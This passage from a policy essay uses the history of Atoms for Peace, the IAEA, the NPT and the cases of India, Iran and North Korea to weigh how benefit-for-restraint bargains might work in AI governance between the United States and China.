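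Secrecy also failed, as Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project and the Soviet Union soon built its own bomb. In the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953), delivered to the UN General Assembly that December, the president conceded that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". A larger stockpile could not protect American cities from a surprise attack either.

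Eisenhower also hoped to slow the arms race and free money for domestic programmes, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Sophia Hatz and a co-author add in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that the initiative served to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence. Congress loosened the secrecy law in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the information and build a civilian industry.

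The United States began offering nuclear technology when it could no longer rely on withholding the technology but still had enough of a lead to make the offer attractive. A government whose chip controls are weakening is in a similar position.

Under Eisenhower's plan, the Soviet Union would be a supplier. The governments "principally involved" would each give a new international agency uranium and fissionable material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity in "power-starved" regions. Each contribution would also leave less material for bombs. Because the first contributions would be small, the scheme could start before the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

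In the speech, Eisenhower did not demand that recipients renounce nuclear weapons. He offered them nothing that would suit China today, because China's position in AI is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1953, a rival with its own programme. He offered the Soviet Union a part in running the scheme, and the nearest equivalent among the AI inducements is a compute consortium.

### A promise about each project

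The agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. Law and Ho, who look for lessons for AI in the agency's history, call this a dual mission to promote and control.

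A country that wanted help had to apply for a particular project. The IAEA's board considered whether the project was feasible and whether the country was unable to obtain the money, materials and equipment itself. If the board approved, the country promised not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors would have access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. If they found a violation and the country did not correct it, the board could stop the assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

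The Statute is especially strict about reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, because plutonium can also be used in bombs. The agency must approve the method and can require a country to deposit any plutonium it does not need for its reactors and research. A country that leaves the agency remains bound by its project agreements.

These promises applied only to the assisted project, so a state could accept a safeguarded reactor and run a separate programme with its own uranium and engineers. The same gap would be serious in an AI agreement with a state that makes its own chips. Inspectors might watch a data centre full of American chips while a Chinese company trained a larger model on Huawei chips elsewhere. China might also not qualify for help on the IAEA's terms, because it could hardly show that it lacked the means to build data centres itself.

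### A promise about the whole country

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) closed that gap for its members. It opened for signature in July 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the text.

The treaty has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III also requires them to accept safeguards on all material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, including material they produced without foreign help.

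In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, Article IV of the NPT gives the non-nuclear-weapon states a right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in exchanges of nuclear technology. Article V offers them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty also promises them some restraint by the nuclear-weapon states, because Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

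The NPT has limited value as a precedent because it recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state, so China has never had to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for reactors. If negotiators copied the NPT's cut-off date and counted every state whose companies had already trained frontier models as an AI power, China would again be in the privileged group. Such a treaty might stop China from helping other countries build frontier models, but it would not limit training in China.

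The NPT also did little to reserve its benefits for members. Article III lets parties supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards cover the material concerned. A state outside the treaty could buy a reactor, let inspectors monitor that reactor's fuel and keep the rest of its programme closed to them, so the offer of reactors gave it little reason to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, did not make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply until 1992.

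### Explosions for hire, and the right to leave

Article V reflects a 1960s hope that engineers could use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or release natural gas. Because a nuclear device built to move earth could also be used as a bomb, non-nuclear-weapon states had to give up making such devices for any purpose. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation and at a price that excluded research and development costs.

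No non-nuclear-weapon state ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States abandoned its programme in the 1970s after disappointing results and public worry about radioactive contamination, and the Soviet Union conducted its last peaceful explosion in 1988. India, which had stayed outside the NPT, described its 1974 test as peaceful. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions.

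Under Article V, the supplier would keep the dangerous device and deliver only its results, much as with hosted access to an AI model. This made it one of the safest benefits in the treaty, but it proved worthless because the service never became practical. The same failure is less likely for access to today's AI models, which already have many users, than for access to a future system whose uses nobody yet knows.

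Article X of the NPT allows any party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their consent. Article X also doesn't require it to return equipment or close plants it acquired with foreign help, so a state could build up its nuclear industry under inspection, then leave and keep it. In the bargaining models, whatever it keeps counts as a lump sum. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and left in 2003.

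### The dispute over Article IV

The first paragraph of Article IV of the NPT protects every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which covers "research, production and use". All parties hold this right equally, but they must respect Articles I and II when they exercise it. In the second paragraph, parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses, with due regard for the needs of developing areas.

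Supplier states have tended to read Article IV of the NPT narrowly, while many developing states read it broadly. Most of the argument is about reprocessing and enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that most readily sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 90% for a weapon.

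| Question | Narrower reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the right cover enrichment and reprocessing? | Article IV names neither, and a right to nuclear energy need not include every way of making fuel. | "Production" is part of the right, and Article III allows safeguarded trade in equipment for producing nuclear material. |
| Must suppliers provide any particular technology? | "Fullest possible" and "in a position to do so" leave the choice to the supplier. | Parties "undertake" to facilitate the exchange, so a supplier needs a reason based on the treaty to refuse a member that keeps its promises. |
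| How far do Articles I and II limit the right? | A programme with a weapons purpose loses protection before anyone makes a weapon. | Safeguards are the agreed test, and a rival's suspicion cannot remove a right. |

On the first question, the text better supports the broader reading. Article III says that safeguards should not hamper exchanges of equipment for the "processing, use or production" of nuclear material. That provision would be odd if non-nuclear-weapon states could not lawfully own such equipment. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II.

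The suppliers nevertheless had good reason to worry. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, many countries were planning or building enrichment and reprocessing plants around 1960, and trade under Atoms for Peace accelerated this. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had done so. Scholars still disagree about how far peaceful aid spread weapons, but a country with an enrichment plant has less left to do if it later decides to build a bomb.

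The suppliers have the better case on the second question. Article IV contains no list of goods. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so they have to judge what each sale might be used for. It is harder to justify a permanent ban on selling a whole class of civilian technology to members that have kept their promises. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state without a working full-scale plant. Developing countries objected that this would add a second division between haves and have-nots to the treaty.

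The third question is the hardest because it depends on intentions. An enrichment plant may look much the same whether the country that owns it wants reactor fuel or the option of a bomb. Under the narrower reading, other governments can consider further evidence, such as secret purchases or research on warheads. But some of those governments have nuclear weapons themselves and may be the country's rivals, so the broader reading relies on inspectors instead.

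### What counts as weapons-grade in AI

The NPT's members had this dispute even though inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is. Hatz and a co-author argue that AI "lacks an obvious 'weapons-grade' equivalent", and that it is currently very difficult to verify that an advanced system is safe. This makes it hard to write a bargain that trades access to benefits for limits on dangerous uses.

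AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, negotiators cannot separate peaceful AI from military AI. A model that helps a company plan deliveries can also help an army with logistics. The commentary also argues that controlling chips is unlikely to work as controlling uranium does, because export controls encourage other countries to develop substitutes. In the review, Hatz also reports that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no counterpart to the release of a model's weights.

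The differences between AI and nuclear technology affect some parts of the nuclear bargain more than others, so AI Frontiers goes too far in concluding that effort spent on nuclear-style institutions is taken from more practical ones. One work in Hatz's review argues that verification could be manageable if it focused on hardware. Another proposes an "NPT+" that would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms for its use and a share in its benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows the Statute's aim of "peace, health and prosperity" and asks how governments could give states an incentive to take part. Any such incentive depends on where the agreement draws the line between permitted and forbidden AI.

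### A line drawn by capability

Hatz and a co-author suggest "if-then commitments". Developers could continue their work unless tests revealed a capability that the parties had agreed in advance to treat as dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

A peaceful-use clause could then promise a great deal. A supplier could offer every model that passed the tests, including new ones, so the benefit would keep its value as AI improved. But the most capable models would also be the most likely to fail, so the recipient might lose access just when it became most useful. A general-purpose model also has many abilities, and a danger in one could block access to all the others. The supplier could avoid this by hosting the model and refusing only the dangerous requests, if it could recognise them reliably.

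The parties would also have to decide who ran the tests. If the supplier did, China might suspect it of claiming to find dangers in whatever it didn't want to share. That would repeat the dispute over whether Article IV lets suppliers choose what to provide. Joint testing would be fairer, but each side would have to show its rival what its newest models could do.

### A line drawn by compute

The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an agreed list. Smaller runs would have no oversight. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, about three times the proposed limit.

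The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If governments tested finished models instead, a dangerous system would already exist by the time they detected it, and they would then have to control its use as well as its training.

A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models over time. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the limit today would need less than the limit in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and better ways of making them.

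The draft agreement would still permit most present-day AI. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition's technical body could allow even large training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A right to peaceful use would therefore be easy to grant, but the draft promises much less exchange of technology. Members could normally get approval to sell AI chips to each other. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block access to the technology that most resembles an enrichment plant. Members would have no right to models they had not trained unless the owner granted access.

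The draft mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as possible rewards for joining. It also counts the freedom to make and own chips under supervision as an incentive, because non-members that did so would risk sanctions or even attack. China already makes and owns chips, so this would mostly be a promise to leave it alone. The research limits could leave China worse off by freezing its chip industry while it is still years behind Nvidia. Hatz concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The draft partly meets this objection by giving China an equal seat and a veto on the council that would run the agreement.

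A supplier could improve the offer by adding hosted access to its existing models. Models soon go out of date in an open race, but these would remain the best available if the agreement froze the training of better ones. If American models were a year ahead when the freeze began, Chinese developers could not close the gap without breaking the agreement, so access would remain valuable for as long as the freeze lasted. The freeze would also increase the reward for cheating, since a single secret training run might put a country ahead of everyone else.

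The draft is much stricter than the NPT about withdrawal. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The drafters concede that withdrawal is difficult to prevent in practice, and mention stronger options that they left out. One is a lock in every new AI chip that would disable the chip unless several members kept renewing their approval. A supplier could put such locks in the chips it exported, but China would have to build them into chips from its own factories. Doing so would restore its rivals' power to deny it chips, which its own industry had ended, and China would probably insist that American chips carry the same locks.

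## How peaceful nuclear aid served weapons programmes in India and Iran

The nuclear bargain could work only if recipients kept civilian help out of weapons programmes. India instead made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada and filled with heavy water from the United States. India never joined the NPT, so its explosion was a failure of Atoms for Peace and not of Article IV. Iran had joined and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but it secretly separated a little plutonium from uranium that it had irradiated in a reactor supplied by the United States.

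### What India received

In April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada would pay for the design and manufacture, supervise the installation and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials, and it promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The Canadian campaign group CCNR (1996) puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as aid.

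The reactor needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium. Such reactors also produce plutonium efficiently. The US Atomic Energy Commission approved the sale of 21 short tons at $28 a pound, about $1.2 million in total, after deciding that the sale served American national security. India promised to use the heavy water for research and other peaceful uses. The reactor started up in July 1960 under the name CIRUS, for Canada-India-Reactor-United States.

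India did not depend on other countries for enriched fuel, which few could make. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load of uranium, although under the 1956 agreement the fuel was to come from Canada or India. By then India had its own uranium metal plant at Trombay, the site of the reactor, which had begun production in 1959, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*.

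The plutonium in used fuel is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, India built a separation plant at Trombay for roughly $7.5 million. The plant used an American method, the Plutonium-Uranium Extraction process (Raina, *A Paradox of Shifting Sands*, 2022). By then, the United States had made much of the necessary chemistry public. *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a 1955 conference where delegates from 73 countries exchanged more than 1,000 papers, some containing formerly secret information. The US Atomic Energy Commission held a symposium on reprocessing in 1959, and Washington gave away 87 libraries of about 60,000 nuclear documents each. People could read all this material without promising anything in return.

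American laboratories also taught Indians in person. GAO counted 65 Indians at the international school and institute at Argonne National Laboratory between 1955 and 1965, and eight at the reactor school at Oak Ridge. The Argonne school's subjects included the design and operation of plants for processing radioactive materials. The teaching was unclassified, and a student's government did not have to sign a peaceful-use agreement. Raina writes that thousands of Indian scientists took part in American nuclear projects. That seems high, since GAO counted about 13,500 researchers from all countries outside the Soviet bloc at the commission's laboratories over 22 years.

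By 1964 India had everything it needed to make plutonium for a bomb. *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, written that May by the State Department's intelligence chief (Hughes 1964), cited a report that India was changing the fuel in its CIRUS reactor every six months. This was unusually quick for research but ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, because fuel left in longer builds up forms of plutonium that are harder to use in a bomb. India also would not need plutonium as reactor fuel for years. Hughes saw no sign of a weapons programme, but thought India might already have taken the first deliberate step towards one by deciding to have uninspected plutonium available on demand.

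India decided later to use plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in a nuclear device. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) cites the historian George Perkovich's conjecture that work on the main components began in spring 1972 and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. India exploded the device on 18 May 1974. CIRUS remained India's main source of plutonium for weapons until a larger reactor took over in the 1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk (2005).

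### A promise that nobody could check

India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and its agreements with Canada and the United States did not clearly rule one out. In 1970 the United States had told India in a formal note that it would not consider explosives made with CIRUS plutonium a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. But the United States had sold the heavy water more than a decade earlier, and India did not accept this reading. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department official's review of India's public statements written on the day of the test, found "no dissimulation", because Gandhi had said a year earlier that India was studying nuclear explosives for peaceful uses. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

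No international inspectors monitored CIRUS. Canada and India had signed their agreement before the IAEA existed, and it contained only minimal safeguards. In June 1968, Canadian nuclear inspectors at Trombay saw data suggesting that India was working towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). Around 1970 India stopped providing statistics on its plutonium production, and Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any explosive. Canada's nuclear regulator concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough plutonium for a first device and pass off the missing material as scrap or processing losses.

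Even after the explosion, American officials would not say that India had broken its promise. The State Department argued that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so nobody could prove whose water had helped make the plutonium. Milhollin (1987) responds in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* that CIRUS started up with American water alone and that a reactor of its kind loses only about 0.3% of its heavy water a year. At that rate, about 96% of the original water would still have been there in 1974, unless India had deliberately removed it.

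### Iran's experiments under safeguards

Iran received nuclear aid as an American ally. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes that the items the United States supplied between 1957 and 1979 included the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. All were for civilian use. Fuhrmann explains that the United States wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's policy on oil prices.

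Nuclear training for Iranians expanded in the 1970s as Iran planned a large nuclear power programme. Iran's atomic energy organisation paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to add places for 50 Iranian students in nuclear engineering. At three American universities that GAO examined in 1977, 48 of the 145 foreign graduate students in nuclear engineering were Iranian. A two-year course at Oak Ridge for staff of Iran's Esfahan Nuclear Technology Center began in mid-1978 and included operating hot cells. The US government waived about $162,000 in charges for the course, partly because it hoped American companies would sell Iran six to eight power reactors. The course ended early in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution, for lack of Iranian money.

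The revolution turned the recipient into an adversary, but the reactor stayed in Tehran. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reconstructs how Iran used it, largely from what Iran admitted that October:

1. In 1977 Iran imported 50 kg of depleted uranium oxide, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. At Iran's request, the IAEA exempted this material from safeguards the following year.
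2. Between 1988 and 1992, staff at Esfahan made about 7 kg of it into pellets. Operators in Tehran placed these in the reactor, where neutrons turned some of the uranium into plutonium.
3. Chemists in Tehran processed 3 kg of the irradiated pellets in three shielded glove boxes and kept the small amount of plutonium they extracted.
4. The exemption ended in 1998 and Iran had to account for the material. It reported about 13 kg as lost in processing, including the 7 kg that had gone into the pellets.

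The IAEA found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to report the work and concealing it. If Iran had declared the experiments, they might well have been lawful under the broader reading of Article IV. In the early 1990s the IAEA was budgeting for expert help to convert the core of a research reactor in Iran. It learned of the plutonium about eleven years after Iran said the experiments had ended, and Electricity Forum's *Iran used plutonium longer than admitted* reports that the agency later found they had continued past that date.

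The experiments produced far too little plutonium for a bomb, but they gave Iranian scientists practice. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian pointed out in 2003 that the scientists now knew how to make the material. Iran said it had wanted to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing chemistry. In November 2003 the IAEA had no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. That finding makes an innocent explanation harder to accept, but it does not prove that the plutonium experiments were part of the effort.

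Safeguards helped inspectors uncover past experiments in Iran. When the IAEA tested Iranian nuclear waste in July 2003, it found traces of a uranium compound that Iran had denied making, and Iran then admitted the experiments that had produced it. Canada and the United States had no comparable way to uncover past work in India. But the prospect of being caught only a decade later does little to deter a government.

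### Material, equipment and people

Peaceful nuclear aid contributed material, equipment and trained people to military or secret work in India and Iran. A supplier keeps a different amount of control over each.

Supplying material gives the supplier the most control, at least when the recipient needs regular deliveries. India had a severe shortage of heavy water in the early 1980s, and Milhollin reports that it left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years because imported heavy water would have come with a peaceful-use requirement. But the supplier has much less control when the material lasts. The heavy water in the CIRUS reactor needed so little topping up that stopping deliveries would hardly have affected the reactor. Control also depends on every supplier asking for the same terms. In 1983 four countries could supply heavy water, and only China did not insist on peaceful use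 and inspection. Milhollin finds strong evidence that India started the Madras reactor with either a secret Chinese shipment or heavy water diverted from inspected stocks.

Equipment is easier for inspectors to watch because it is large and stays in one place. A contract can require the recipient to return it, although few governments would try to remove a radioactive reactor from a country that refused. India's CIRUS reactor ran until 2010. Engineers can also copy the equipment. India based its Madras reactor on the design of one that Canada had supplied for Rajasthan. The agreement with Canada did not forbid copying, so India treated the Madras reactor as its own and free of restrictions. India's Dhruva research reactor, started in 1985, was a larger version of CIRUS.

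A supplier has almost no control over the people it has trained. It cannot take back an engineer's knowledge of how to separate plutonium, and the engineer can teach others without the supplier knowing. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count fuel rods, but they cannot keep track of what people know. The supplier can still refuse further training. In 1976 South Africa's uranium enrichment company tried to place a scientist with American researchers working on laser enrichment, and at least three institutions refused. But South Africans had already trained at Argonne, and one of them had become the company's general manager.

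Suppliers would also find it hard to decide which subjects to close to foreign researchers. GAO examined the professional backgrounds of 1,153 people who worked on nuclear weapons at two American laboratories. Only 75 came from nuclear engineering and related nuclear sciences, while 380 were general physicists and 217 were mechanical engineers. Laboratory officials told GAO that most foreign researchers already knew the relevant theory when they arrived and learned little there that a weapons programme would need. They added that many stayed and became Americans, so the supplier gained their skills.

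Joint research would create the same problem for an AI supplier, because the recipient's engineers could use the skills they gained in their own frontier programme. Hosted access avoids handing over equipment, but a developer can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

### Would the programmes have existed anyway?

India almost certainly would have had a nuclear programme without Atoms for Peace. It set up an atomic energy commission in 1948 and signed a cooperation agreement with France in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech. According to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, France offered India power reactors without safeguards, but India chose partly safeguarded American ones in 1963 because they came with a cheap loan. If Canada had refused to help in 1956, India might therefore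 have turned to France.

The aid nevertheless saved India money and probably several years. Canada paid more than half the cost of CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water that India still could not make in sufficient quantity more than 20 years later. India built the Dhruva reactor itself 25 years after CIRUS started, so 25 years is a rough upper limit on the time saved. The true figure is probably much lower because India would have had more reason to hurry without CIRUS, although its engineers would also have had less experience.

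Foreign aid made a nuclear test possible sooner, but it does not explain why Indian leaders chose to test when they did. India had the means to begin weapons development by 1964 but waited ten years to test. During that time, India fought a war with Pakistan, the United States grew closer to China, and intelligence indicated that Pakistan had begun its own weapons programme.

For Iran, American help probably made less difference to the supply of bomb material. The Tehran reactor produced only small quantities of plutonium, and Iran's main route to a weapon was uranium enrichment, for which it obtained centrifuge designs originally taken from the European company Urenco. Training may have mattered more, since trained people could work on any part of the programme. The Oak Ridge trainees came from the centre that later made the uranium pellets, but this does not show that any of them worked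 on the pellets. GAO concluded in 1979 that nobody could accurately estimate how much American training had contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Case histories can trace a physical connection between aid and weapons well. The documents on CIRUS leave little doubt about where the plutonium came from and which promises covered it. Case histories are much weaker evidence of how often aid leads to weapons, because historians study India and Iran for what went wrong. Japan sent 121 people to the same Argonne and Oak Ridge schools, more than India's 73, and has never built a bomb. The history of one country also cannot show what it would have done without help.

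### How the suppliers responded

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but the Soviet Union supplied what Canada had withheld. A supplier acting alone could therefore punish India only by giving business to a competitor. French officials were divided, with the atomic energy commission sending its Indian counterpart a congratulatory telegram while the foreign ministry began to renegotiate France's nuclear contracts with India.

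US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards in India had also been "lousy", decided to bring the main exporters together. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how this became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A committee of NPT members already kept a list of goods that required safeguards, but it left out technology such as reprocessing methods. France had not signed the treaty and did not belong to the committee, so it could have undercut the other exporters. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" against poorer countries, and agreed to take part only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

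Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Cold War rivals cooperated because neither side wanted more nuclear-armed states. The group's first guidelines listed exports that required IAEA safeguards and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The terms were modest because every member had to agree to them. Canada wanted buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, but France objected and the guidelines left this out. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1992 it added controls on dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help to make weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)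 at a Glance*. The group exempted India from its inspection requirement in 2008.

The United States moved faster on its own, passing a 1978 law that barred exports of reactor fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states that had not opened all their facilities to inspection. India refused, which put at risk the American fuel supply for its two reactors at Tarapur. Washington then arranged for France to take over deliveries, and the first French shipment arrived in 1983. Milhollin thinks India was probably bluffing when it threatened to end safeguards at Tarapur if the fuel stopped, since any other supplier would have imposed stricter terms. The two governments also disagreed about whether India's promises would outlast the 30-year supply agreement, whose text did not settle the matter. India held that it could use the accumulated plutonium as it liked from 1993, while the State Department held that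 the restrictions were permanent.

Rules on training also tightened. From 1977 the IAEA gave fellowships in sensitive technologies only to people whose governments accepted safeguards on the facilities that would benefit. American laboratories largely barred foreigners from research on reprocessing, enrichment and heavy water, and applicants from India and South Africa needed approval from Washington for any research post. But GAO found in 1979 that the US government took no account of NPT membership when it awarded fellowships or admitted foreign researchers.

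George Vest, the American diplomat who helped set up the suppliers' group, thought its guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop countries from developing nuclear weapons on their own. India already had the engineers, a working reactor and designs to copy. A group of AI suppliers formed now would have the same difficulty with China.

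## What happened when states that could already build were offered benefits

When withholding a technology no longer stops a state from building it, a supplier can try offering the state benefits in exchange for restraint. The United States did this with Russia in 1993, North Korea in 1994 and India from 2005. Russia had inherited the Soviet rocket industry, North Korea had a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, and India had tested nuclear weapons. All three could have continued their programs without American help, as China increasingly can with AI chips.

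### North Korea: power reactors for a freeze

In spring 1994 North Korean engineers unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and a partly finished plant nearby could extract it. The US government considered bombing the site, but after former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it on 21 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, the agreement ended an 18-month crisis.

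North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme and eventually dismantle it. KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal, lists four frozen facilities: the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water power reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. South Korea and Japan would pay for most of the construction. The United States also promised to relax trade restrictions, move towards normal diplomatic relations and formally assure North Korea that it would not attack it with nuclear weapons.

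The two sides were to act in steps. Oil deliveries would begin within three months, according to Atomic Archive's copy of the *Agreed Framework*. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, explains that North Korea had to comply fully with IAEA safeguards only once a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. Until then it could keep its past plutonium production secret. American intelligence agencies judged that North Korea had probably made at least one nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

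In the bargaining models' terms, the oil was a continuing payment and the reactors were a lump sum delivered in stages. The suppliers would have kept some influence after finishing the reactors, because light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad.

The freeze lasted eight years. International inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and the fuel rods remained in sealed containers. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The United States spent roughly $400 million on the consortium, mostly for oil, which was cheap given what the freeze prevented.

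The suppliers delivered slowly. The light-water reactors were due by 2003, but KEDO did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002. The oil often arrived late, and the United States did not lift its main trade restrictions until 2000. One reason was that the Framework was an executive agreement, which President Clinton could sign without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* points out that carrying it out still depended on Congress. Republicans won both houses less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked giving North Korea any benefits.

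### Who broke the Agreed Framework

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Kelly's delegation reported that the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied having admitted it. KEDO stopped the oil deliveries in December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the small reactor and left the NPT in January 2003. It extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

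The United States said North Korea broke the deal by enriching uranium. None of the four frozen facilities was an enrichment plant, but the Framework also required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment. North Korea said the United States had already defaulted. The reactors were years late, the two countries still had no diplomatic relations, and President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

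Some American officials who had worked on the deal put more blame on Washington's reaction. The online encyclopaedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, as saying the US government had known of the cheating since 1998. The Clinton administration kept the deal going anyway, but the Bush administration, which had been sceptical of it from the start, let it collapse.

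Later evidence supports the charge that North Korea was cheating more than it supports the alarm about the scale of the cheating. Pakistan's president said the engineer A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea about two dozen centrifuges, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000. But in 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that US agencies had only moderate confidence that the enrichment effort was continuing. In 2002 North Korea was probably still years away from a bomb made with enriched uranium, while the plutonium in its fuel rods was months away from being usable.

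North Korea's breach was therefore the more serious one, but stopping the oil was a poor response because it ended the payment for a freeze that was working in order to punish work on a slower route to a bomb. An AI agreement could produce the same dilemma if inspectors confirmed that China's large data centres were within the limits while intelligence agencies suspected a small secret project elsewhere. Cutting off every benefit would punish the cheating, but would also release the large data centres from their limits.

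### India: nuclear trade for a state outside the treaty

India tested five more nuclear devices in 1998, and by 2005 it was short of uranium for its power reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group would not sell it any unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that the United States would change its law and persuade the group to let India buy reactors, fuel and technology without meeting that condition.

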